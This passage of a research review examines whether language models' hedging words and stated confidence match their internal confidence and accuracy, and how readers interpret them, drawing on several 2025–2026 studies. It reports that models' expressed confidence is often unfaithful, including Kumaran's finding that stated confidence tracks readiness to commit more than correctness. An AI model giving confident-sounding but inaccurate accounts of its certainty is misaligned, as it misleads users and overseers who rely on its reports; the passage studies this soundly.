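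### More models and a better judge

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the exercise with 16 models and 10 datasets. They also checked the scoring of decisiveness more closely, by inserting hedges into 300 answers and comparing the scores with people's ratings of those hedges. The correlation was only 0.21 for the 2024 scoring set-up and 0.67 for their own, which reached 0.68 on a separate collection of 800 texts of various lengths. The 2024 scores for hedged answers were therefore probably noisy, but scoring doesn't need to be fine-grained to detect that models weren't hedging at all.

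The larger study found much the same. Without instructions to express uncertainty, average decisiveness stayed near 1.0 even when models were very unsure. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, average faithfulness ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, below the 0.71 that a model would score by attaching "likely" to every answer. The correlation between a model's average decisiveness and its average confidence across datasets was statistically distinguishable from zero for only 2 of the 16 models.

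Some of the individual scores look too low. Two models score 0.00 on one dataset, and adding certain methods that aim to match confidence to accuracy brought other scores down to between 0.10 and 0.29. On answers with one claim, even the worst possible wording would average 0.25. That wording would be fully decisive whenever confidence is below 0.5 and fully dismissive whenever it is above. The calculation may have counted empty confidence bins as zeros, which would lower scores on easy datasets, where models are rarely unsure. The conclusion in *MetaFaith* that those methods badly damage faithfulness should therefore be treated with caution. The weak correlations don't have this problem.

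A single decisiveness score also doesn't show how much readers disagree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a Beta distribution to represent the confidence that a piece of wording conveys, and measures faithfulness as a divergence instead of a distance between two points. The distribution could be narrow for "about even" and wide for "possible".

### Consistency on the model's own terms

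A model scores worse on all these measures if it uses words differently from people. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" when, and only when, its internal confidence is about 90%. It will get a low faithfulness score because readers take "perhaps" to mean something near 50%. But someone who worked with the model for long enough could learn that its "perhaps" means about 90%, much as an official can learn one analyst's vocabulary.

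Liu and Cohan tested whether models have such a private vocabulary. For each hedge, or marker, they computed its *marker internal confidence* (MIC), the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses the marker:

$$\text{MIC}_{E,M,D} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E} \text{conf}_M(s)$$

The sum runs over the $S$ sentences containing marker $E$ in model $M$'s answers to dataset $D$. If a model writes "likely" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the MIC of "likely" is 0.6. The formula doesn't account for how people interpret the word, so a model can do well with any vocabulary as long as it uses it consistently.

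The experiment covered 13 models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets of trivia, science, commonsense and language questions. Liu and Cohan prompted the models to hedge precisely, with at most one marker per sentence. They kept markers that appeared at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

They then learned each marker's value from one part of a dataset and measured how far it was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker. The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. Every model had a larger error on the different dataset. They also ranked the markers by MIC in each dataset and correlated the rankings between datasets, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

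| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank consistency, all markers | Rank consistency, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
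| Llama3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The small errors within a dataset are limited evidence that a model's words track its confidence. If a model is about 0.9 confident in nearly everything it writes on a task, 0.9 is a good guess for any sentence and the marker adds no information. The spread of MIC values suggests that this is common. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of a model's MIC values was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. Inconsistent use would produce this narrow range, because the average confidence for a marker used in both sure and unsure answers would be close to the model's overall average.

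The last two columns show how much of the apparent order came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed these sentences, rank consistency fell for 11 of the 13 models, including a drop from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The difference between hedging and not hedging accounted for most of the stability across tasks, and the choice of hedge was much less informative.

A closer look at Qwen3-32B softens this a little. These are its MIC values for four common words on obscure facts (PopQA), short factual questions chosen for difficulty (SimpleQA), a test of spotting false answers (HaluEval) and science exam questions (SciQ):

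| Word | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

This model's "probably" has a higher value than its "possibly" on all 11 datasets, so a reader who assumes that the model is surer when it says "probably" will be right on average. Removing one item from the ranking changed the model's correlation so much that the rankings must be short, and in a short ranking, swapping near-synonyms such as "likely" and "probably" lowers the correlation a lot.

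When this model says "likely", its confidence is 0.57 on the hard factual questions and 0.96 on the science questions. It is also more confident when it says "possibly" on a science question than when it says "probably" about an obscure fact. A reader who attached a fixed number to any of these words would therefore misjudge the model's confidence. The subject of the question is often a better guide to that confidence than the hedge is.

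Qwen3-32B sometimes hedged answers even when its internal confidence was 1.00. It wrote that it was "likely" that the gas in fizzy drinks is carbon dioxide. It also wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", although its average confidence when it used "uncertain" on that dataset was 0.35. The instruction to hedge may have encouraged hedges the model wouldn't otherwise have written. But with ordinary prompts, the models in the earlier studies hardly hedged, so without the instruction there would have been few markers to study.

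Within each family, larger models tended to have smaller errors. Their MIC values also formed several separate clusters, which suggests a few coarse levels of confidence, but they didn't spread their markers over a wider range. Liu and Cohan also tried telling four models in the prompt that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, but this narrowed the spread of MIC values further for all four.

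An earlier version of this experiment used accuracy in place of internal confidence. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) scored each marker by the share of answers containing it that were correct, for seven models and seven datasets. On new questions from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8 percentage points, about half the 17 points for confidence that the models stated as numbers. On other datasets, the error rose to 18 points and the advantage disappeared. The average rank consistency was 0.21, and the highest for any model was 0.37. Although they used different standards, both experiments found that markers work tolerably within one kind of question and poorly across kinds.

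Models can word a probability fairly consistently when someone else supplies it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models generally chose the same word when they saw the same forecast again. A model that hedges its own answer has to get the probability from its internal state, and some of the inconsistency may come from that step.

### A lexicon learned from a model's answers

Because a model's hedges may not mean what people's hedges mean, Duan and colleagues worked out a separate lexicon for models. They first tested how well the human meanings predicted whether a model's answers were right. They used a table of human ratings to convert the hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers, then checked whether higher numbers went with right answers. The human values predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o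 on science questions, they beat two standard measures, one based on token probabilities and one on the variety of meanings in repeated answers, by about 5 points of AUC. The one exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its AUC there was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means its more confident wording went with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones.

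Their method for learning a lexicon, VOCAL, gives each expression an adjustable value. An answer's confidence $c_y$ is the average value of the expressions in it, and the method adjusts the values to reduce the following loss over the training answers:

$$-z\log c_y - (1-z)\log(1-c_y)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is large for high confidence in a wrong answer and for low confidence in a right one. If each answer contained only one expression, the best value for an expression would be the share of answers containing it that were right. Liu, Zong and colleagues computed this share directly.

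Rare expressions appear in too few answers to determine their values, so VOCAL adds a penalty when similar expressions receive different values. By default, it measures similarity by the overlap in three-part sequences, presumably runs of three letters, since many of the expressions are single words. This is an odd choice because "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct three-letter runs, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty therefore pulls the values of opposites together but not those of synonyms. It is small by default, but it has the most effect on the rare expressions it is supposed to help.

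The learned order differs from the human one in places. For GPT-4o on the science questions, the learned values were 0.710 for "I think" and 0.677 for "almost certain", whereas people put them at 0.63 and 0.92. All the learned values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, rounded to three decimals, so "I think" is only one step above "almost certain". The values also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they were rescaled and that the zero for "likely" means it had the lowest value, not that answers using it were never right. "Very likely" is a stronger example of a reversal. People rate it well above "I think", but in GPT-4o's learned lexicon it is 11 steps below.

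On the mathematics problems where the human table failed, the learned lexicon raised GPT-4o's AUC for predicting correctness from 0.41 to about 0.60. The table below compares the lexicon with the better of two scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer.

| Dataset | Model | AUC, learned lexicon | AUC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | GPT-4o | 0.700 | 0.663 |
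| SciQ (science) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.717 | 0.568 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.715 | 0.567 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.679 | 0.580 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.573 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.645 | 0.627 |

An AUC of about 0.70 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but too low to rely on alone. When Duan and colleagues learned the lexicon from one model's science answers and applied it to another's, AUC was still between 0.60 and 0.72, so models share part of their vocabulary. An auditor could use either this lexicon or the human one, but an ordinary reader has only the human one, so the two are suited to different questions.

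### Commitment and correctness

A model's stated confidence could also track something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a design borrowed from experiments on rats and other animals. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, either on a ten-step verbal scale or from 0 to 100. In a separate prompt, the model then saw its answer and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know" instead. Nothing in the first stage mentioned this choice.

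Reported confidence predicted the choice to send or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference in AUC, which measures how well the ratings separate two groups of answers, averaged 0.16 across eight models, four datasets and variations in the prompts. Calibrated token probabilities showed no reliable difference of this kind.

The gap alone proves little, because it would appear even in a model that honestly estimates its chance of being right and withholds every answer below 50%. That model's confidence would perfectly predict whether it answers, but would predict correctness only imperfectly, because some answers given with 80% confidence are wrong.

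Kumaran therefore removed from each rating whatever the token probabilities could account for and examined the remainder. If the remainder were further evidence about the answer, it should predict both withholding and correctness. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder on the verbal scale predicted withholding with a median AUC of 0.64 but correctness only at chance (0.49). This is good evidence that the ratings contain something besides an estimate of correctness, provided the token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. That is doubtful for the four reasoning models, because much of their uncertainty is spread through the reasoning instead of the final answer. Their token probabilities often predicted correctness less well than their ratings did. The gap between the two AUCs was just as large in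 these models, but this explanation is less certain for them.

Measurements inside Gemma 4, an open model from Google, support the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on internal activations recorded immediately after the model answered, before it was told that it could withhold its answer. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.66. Shifting the activations in a direction associated with low reported confidence made the model withhold more answers, even after Kumaran removed the part of that direction associated with token probabilities.

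For an overseer, high reported confidence from such a model is closer to "this answer is fit to send" than to "this answer is right". The two overlap, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but they differ when a model is ready to send an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious or assured without tying that tone to accuracy, though the experiments don't test this. The experiments also used ratings that the model gave on request, and the results might not hold for a "likely" in the middle of an answer.

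### Internal features that govern hedging

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single direction in a model's internal activations governs how much uncertainty its wording expresses. The position along this direction correlated only moderately with how much the model's answers varied in meaning when it answered the same question repeatedly. The mismatch between the two predicted false answers better than the variation alone did. Adjusting the activations along this direction as the model wrote reduced confident false statements in short answers by about 30%.

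Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on stories about hidden objects. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say that it is. Because the story determines what is uncertain, the researchers knew when the model should hedge.

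When the story left the question open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it could choose words such as "might", in 27% if it had to write "I don't know", and in 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. A user who saw "might" and asked for a score would usually have got a 5. (The request was slightly ambiguous. A 5 could mean certainty that the story doesn't settle the question.)

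The model used assertive wording by default. A broad set of features active in both kinds of story supported this wording, while a small set of dedicated features overrode it to produce "might" or "could". When Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened 20 of these dedicated features, 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences became hedged. When they suppressed the same features in stories where the model had hedged correctly, almost every hedge disappeared. Suppressing the top 20 features specific to certainty had no effect. Strengthening the uncertainty features also turned 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know", but it changed only one of 241 overconfident scores, because the model was already almost certain to give a 5.

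This result comes from one small model and covers only uncertainty that can be read off the premises. Doubt about a half-remembered fact may work differently. Still, the result suggests how a model could sound overconfident without making a mistaken estimate. The model writes flat statements by default, so it will write one whenever the override is too weak.

### Whether a hedge needs an intended probability

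One view is that readers shouldn't expect a model's hedges to reflect a probability. A model learns to write "likely" by predicting human text, in which people hedge out of politeness, habit and genre convention as well as doubt. On this view, the model reproduces that pattern without intending any probability, so readers have nothing to misunderstand. According to Duan and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues proposed a version of this explanation in 2023, attributing models' sensitivity to hedges to mimicry of their training text. Liu, Zong and colleagues write that models "do not truly understand epistemic markers". The "likely" that Qwen3-32B attached to carbon dioxide seems to be an example, since the prompt asked for hedged answers.

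A word can carry information without anyone intending it to, just as the width of a tree ring is evidence of that year's weather. An overseer needs to know whether the word goes with a higher or lower chance of being right. It usually does, since even the human lexicon beat chance in seven of Duan and colleagues' eight tests. Liu, Zong and colleagues, despite their remark about understanding, say that markers that don't match human usage could still be useful if the model applied them consistently. Human speakers don't always have a number in mind either. Kent's colleagues agreed on "serious possibility" though their odds differed widely.

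Imitation of phrases alone also doesn't fully explain the experiments on internal features. An internal state controls whether the model hedges, and changing that state changes the wording predictably. The model may still have learned this behaviour by imitation. But the state is only moderately related to how stable the model's answers are, and Kumaran's results suggest that confidence ratings reflect readiness to commit to an answer as much as evidence for it.

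The reply is therefore right that hedges carry information, but they don't have a stable meaning for readers. A speaker who intends "likely" to mean about 70% can use it the same way on a subject they have never discussed before. A statistical association between a model's words and its confidence may not hold for a new kind of question, so it has to be measured again for each kind. The errors that Liu and Cohan found across datasets show that it can fail to carry over from one dataset to another. A property manager who had learned what "likely" meant from Qwen3-32B's answers to science questions would expect an internal confidence of 0.96 when the model used the word about a lease. If the model treated leases as it treats hard factual questions, its internal confidence would be 0.57.

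## How likely readers think a model's answer is to be right

Readers can judge a model's answer by its probability words, its length, the quality of its reasons and what they already know about the subject. Experiments on perceived confidence allow all of these to influence the judgment. Participants read an answer that a model wrote and estimate the probability that it is right. Researchers then compare the estimates with whether the answers are right and with the model's internal confidence.

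### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested 301 people in the United States with answers from three models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

Each participant saw 40 questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default when told to justify their answers. After each explanation, they estimated the probability that the model was right.

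The researchers then compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities. They call the difference in calibration error (ECE) the *calibration gap* and the difference in AUC the *discrimination gap*. The "matched wording" columns in the table come from a second experiment, described below.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | ECE, readers, matched wording | AUC, model | AUC, readers | AUC, readers, matched wording |
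|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence was a much better guide. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap was small for trivia, where GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident.

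The choice of questions could explain some of the overestimation, but it can't be the main explanation. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which brought in more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who knew its usual record would have overestimated its accuracy there. However, PaLM2 was about as accurate on the selected questions as on the full set (50% and 51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error. The choice of questions also doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends on how readers ranked the answers and not on how high their estimates were overall.

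Newer models probably have a similar amount of information to pass on about whether their answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a review of published results, finds that confidence measures typically separate right from wrong factual answers with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that recent models are much better calibrated than older ones, but that their ability to predict which tasks they would fail improved on one of two benchmarks and stagnated or got worse on the other.

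### Hedges and length

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave another 179 people nine kinds of rewritten explanation. Each combined one of three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with one of three lengths. The long GPT-3.5 explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and the shortest kind gave only the certainty phrase and the answer, in about nine words. The researchers varied the certainty phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence, so any effect on readers came from the text.

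For all three models, as expected, readers gave the lowest estimates that an answer was right after "I am not sure" and the highest after "I am sure". Readers agreed moderately well with one another about the nine kinds of text, with an average correlation between readers of about 0.55 for multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia.

The hedge may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers told the models to explain why they weren't sure, which changed the reasons as well as the tone. In one physics example, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure the answer was A, then gave D as the correct answer. A reader could reasonably lose confidence because of that contradiction. The versions without reasons avoid this problem.

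Readers were also more confident in an answer when its explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when it came with only the hedge. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the hedge alone, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference between the two.

These figures also suggest that the default explanations did little to help readers judge answers. In the second experiment, readers who saw only a hedge and an answer scored 0.57. The hedges were unrelated to accuracy, so these readers must have relied mostly on the question, the answer and their own knowledge. With the default explanations, readers scored only 0.59 or 0.60.

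Long explanations had a somewhat more favourable effect in a later experiment. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Participants knew some science but generally couldn't solve the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The last column below is derived from the study's accuracy figures.

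| Shown with the answer | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Showing readers the model's full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. Palod and colleagues are therefore too harsh on it when they conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Readers were equally accurate overall (60%) with the full reasoning and with arguments on both sides, though they accepted fewer wrong answers with the latter. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of about 5 points could easily be chance.

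### Matching the wording to internal confidence

If people respond to hedges in the right order, a model could help them by using stronger wording when it is more confident. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a rule that chooses the wording from the model's internal confidence $p$ and two thresholds:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

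The researchers simulated this rule using data from the second experiment, so no participant used a model that followed it. They kept only the estimates where the confidence phrase the participant saw happened to match the rule. For example, they dropped an estimate if the participant had seen "I am sure" but the rule required "not sure".

With matched wording, readers' AUC rose from about 0.59–0.60 to 0.65–0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. In another experiment, 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound either more or less sure. The results were similar, with AUCs of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM2.

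Selecting trials this way is a reasonable shortcut because the hedges were varied independently of the model's confidence. But the headline figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best combination of AUC and calibration error on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, a little over half the improvement shown in the table. That average includes some poor thresholds, so a developer who chose sensibly would probably get results between the average and the headline figures.

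The simulation could also underestimate the benefit. The hedges participants saw were unrelated to accuracy, so anyone who noticed had good reason to ignore them. People who used a model with informative hedges might learn to rely on them more.

The best thresholds don't match the ordinary meanings of the phrases. For GPT-4o mini, the rule used "I am sure" for any internal confidence above 0.60, and "I am somewhat sure" only between 0.50 and 0.60. An answer like the one in the lease example, with an internal confidence of just over 0.60, could come with "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, "sure" started at 0.75. The low threshold worked for trivia partly because GPT-4o mini's answers were right more often than its internal confidence implied. Improving readers' average estimates is therefore a different goal from using each phrase in its ordinary sense.

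Better estimates didn't lead to better answers, because most participants knew too little to improve on the model's. After judging the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, participants gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Sounding sure and being right

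Some studies measure how confident an answer sounds to readers, and others measure how likely readers think it is to be right. The two measures can differ widely, because an answer can sound confident to a reader who thinks it is wrong.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected the first kind of rating for sentences by more recent models. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers to factual questions at five levels of confidence. Online workers then rated how confident each sentence sounded from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore whether it was true. These are some of the ratings:

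| Wording | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that…" | 90, 85, 95, 88, 92 | 90 |
| A plain statement with no hedge | 80, 70, 75, 85, 78 | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that…" | 70, 75, 80, 65, 60 | 70 |
| "I would say…" | 60, 65, 55, 70, 62 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been…" | 50, 55, 60, 45, 65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm…" | 30, 40, 35, 25, 45 | 35 |

Readers rated the plain statement at 78, although automated scoring of decisiveness usually treats such a sentence as fully confident. This is only one example, but it suggests readers may think an answer could be wrong even when the model doesn't hedge.

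The ratings make readers look more consistent than they are. The instructions gave workers sample scores, such as 60 for "I believe" and 30 for "It might have been". Tao and colleagues then discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. They kept only the 1,622 of 10,000 sentences that still had at least three of their five ratings. They acknowledge that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple". The collection is therefore useful for finding a typical rating but not for studying disagreement.

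They also used the ratings to train a small program that predicts how confident a sentence sounds. Its scores for the models' own answers to hard factual questions give a rough idea of how well a reader could tell right answers from wrong ones by tone alone. With an ordinary prompt, the AUC was 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.50, which is chance, for GPT-5. With an instruction to hedge when uncertain, it was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.53 for GPT-5. Even a very careful reader would therefore have learned almost nothing from GPT-5's tone about which answers to doubt. These figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

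In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 chose one from a set that the person couldn't see. The 210 British participants read recorded exchanges and rated the same messages from 0 to 100 on both how confident the model sounded and how likely it was to have chosen the right piece. The model had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

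Each participant saw one of five versions. The researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to some messages, and hedges to some of those. In one version, they hedged only the wrong choices, which requires information that a real model wouldn't have. In another, they hedged wherever the model's estimate of its own uncertainty was high.

| Version | How confident it sounds | How likely to be right | Gap between right and wrong choices |
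|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 78 | 0 |
| With description | 86 | 67 | 17 |
| Description, hedges on wrong choices | 59 | 56 | 28 |
| Description, hedges from model's uncertainty | 57 | 62 | 9 |
| Original message, puzzle board visible | 83 | 54 | 27 |

The last column shows how much higher participants rated right choices than wrong ones. Descriptions created this difference without changing how confident the model sounded, because participants could compare the described piece with the one they wanted. Seeing the board had the same effect. So readers can judge a confident-sounding answer much less likely to be right when they can check it against something.

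Hedges affected how confident an answer sounded to readers much more than how likely they thought it was to be right. When the researchers added a hedge to a wrong choice, its confidence rating fell by 50 points, from 86 to 36, but its rating for being right fell by only 17, from 63 to 46. Using the confidence rating of 36 as the reader's estimate that the choice was right would therefore give a figure 10 points too low. This is a problem for any study that infers what readers believe from ratings of tone.

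Participants also trusted misplaced hedges, since nothing in a hedge itself shows readers that it is misplaced. In this experiment, the model's estimate of its own uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying errors. When that estimate triggered a hedge, the average rating fell from 82 to 59 for right choices and from 62 to 52 for wrong ones. These averages come from only 13 right and 29 wrong choices, so the difference between the two falls is uncertain.

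### What people think "confidence" means

Asking readers for a number misses another source of misunderstanding. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) began *When Should I Trust This?* with hour-long interviews of eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. They showed the participants mock-ups of medical answers with a "high" or "low" confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or a sentence such as "I can't confirm this information".

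All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the information would mean. The interviews turned up four interpretations:

- the chance that the answer is right;
- the share of the answer that is right;
- how closely the answer matches its source;
- proof that the chatbot has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between interpretations within one interview. Most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, though some objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it.

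These interpretations call for different actions. Suppose the chatbot in the lease example marks a ten-sentence answer "85% confident". If 85% is the chance that the answer is right, it is above the manager's threshold of 0.70 and the manager can skip the check. If it is the share of the answer that is right, one or two sentences are wrong, and the manager needs to find out whether the one about leaving early is among them. If it describes how closely the answer matches a source, the answer could still be wrong, because the source could be a guide to leases in another country. If it means that the chatbot has checked the lease, the manager seems to have nothing left to do. An experiment that asked readers for a number might miss these differences, because readers with any of the four interpretations could answer 85.

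A sample of eight young people can show that these interpretations exist but not how common they are. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly, but asked about habits and attitudes, not the meaning of confidence. For health topics, 79% said it was important to know if the chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

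Users in the survey also rated chatbot answers they had seen at 3.4 out of 5 for accuracy, and about four in five had noticed a false one in the past month. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise. They don't seem to trust answers blindly before reading them, which makes general credulity a less likely explanation for overestimates.

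### Labels, percentages and confidence language

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and answer. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of five indicators: a small confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, icons for sources, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). They also rated their trust in the chatbot and other impressions. They then learned whether the answer was right and repeated some of the ratings.

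The effects were small. The table gives them as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The value comparing high with low confidence is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Comparison | Measure | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| High over low confidence, all formats | accuracy | 0.17 |
| Right over wrong answers | accuracy | 0.16 |
| Label over percentage | trust | 0.13 |
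| Source icons over percentage | trust | 0.16 |
| Sources with confidence language over bubble | enough information to judge | 0.14 |
| Right over wrong answers, after the truth came out | trust | 1.94 |

Readers rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. With a $d$ of 0.17, a random person from the high-confidence group would give a higher rating than a random person from the low-confidence group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The size of the effect did not detectably differ between percentages, labels and sentences, even though the percentages were as far apart as 85% and 30%.

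The comparisons between formats are weak evidence of which one people understood best, because each format's average combines its high-confidence and low-confidence versions. A perfectly clear indicator would raise ratings in the high-confidence version and lower them in the low-confidence version, and the two effects would partly cancel out. The label's higher average for trust means that it made a better impression overall. The gap between the high and low versions is a better measure of whether readers understood the message.

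Some of the materials may also have weakened the effect. The low-confidence version of the physics answer made routine use of Newton's second law and then said there "may be disagreement in the math world", a warning that anyone who remembered the formula could ignore. Every version of the medical answer, including the high-confidence ones, told readers to consult a professional.

The accuracy scale is ambiguous in the same way as the word "confidence". A reader might choose 4 because they think one sentence in an otherwise good answer is wrong, or because they think the whole answer is probably right. These ratings therefore can't be turned into probabilities or tested for calibration.

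Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, as one would expect, since they no longer needed a clue. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong one.

The level of confidence still slightly affected how much people changed their minds. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, since people react badly to a confident mistake. But high confidence had already raised accuracy ratings by about 0.15 points, so the larger drop may only reflect a higher starting point. And if a chatbot expressed less confidence in every answer to limit the loss of trust, readers could no longer recognise the answers that warranted high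 confidence.

### Practice, expertise and stakes

People who use the same chatbot every day can learn how often it is right when it sounds sure, but study participants who see a single screenshot can't. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study saw 40 questions but got no feedback on them.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how fast people learn from feedback. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, an AI's judgement of which colour had the most, and its confidence as a percentage. They guessed whether the AI was right and then found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

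They describe how participants converted the stated confidence $c$ into a perceived probability $v$ with this equation:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

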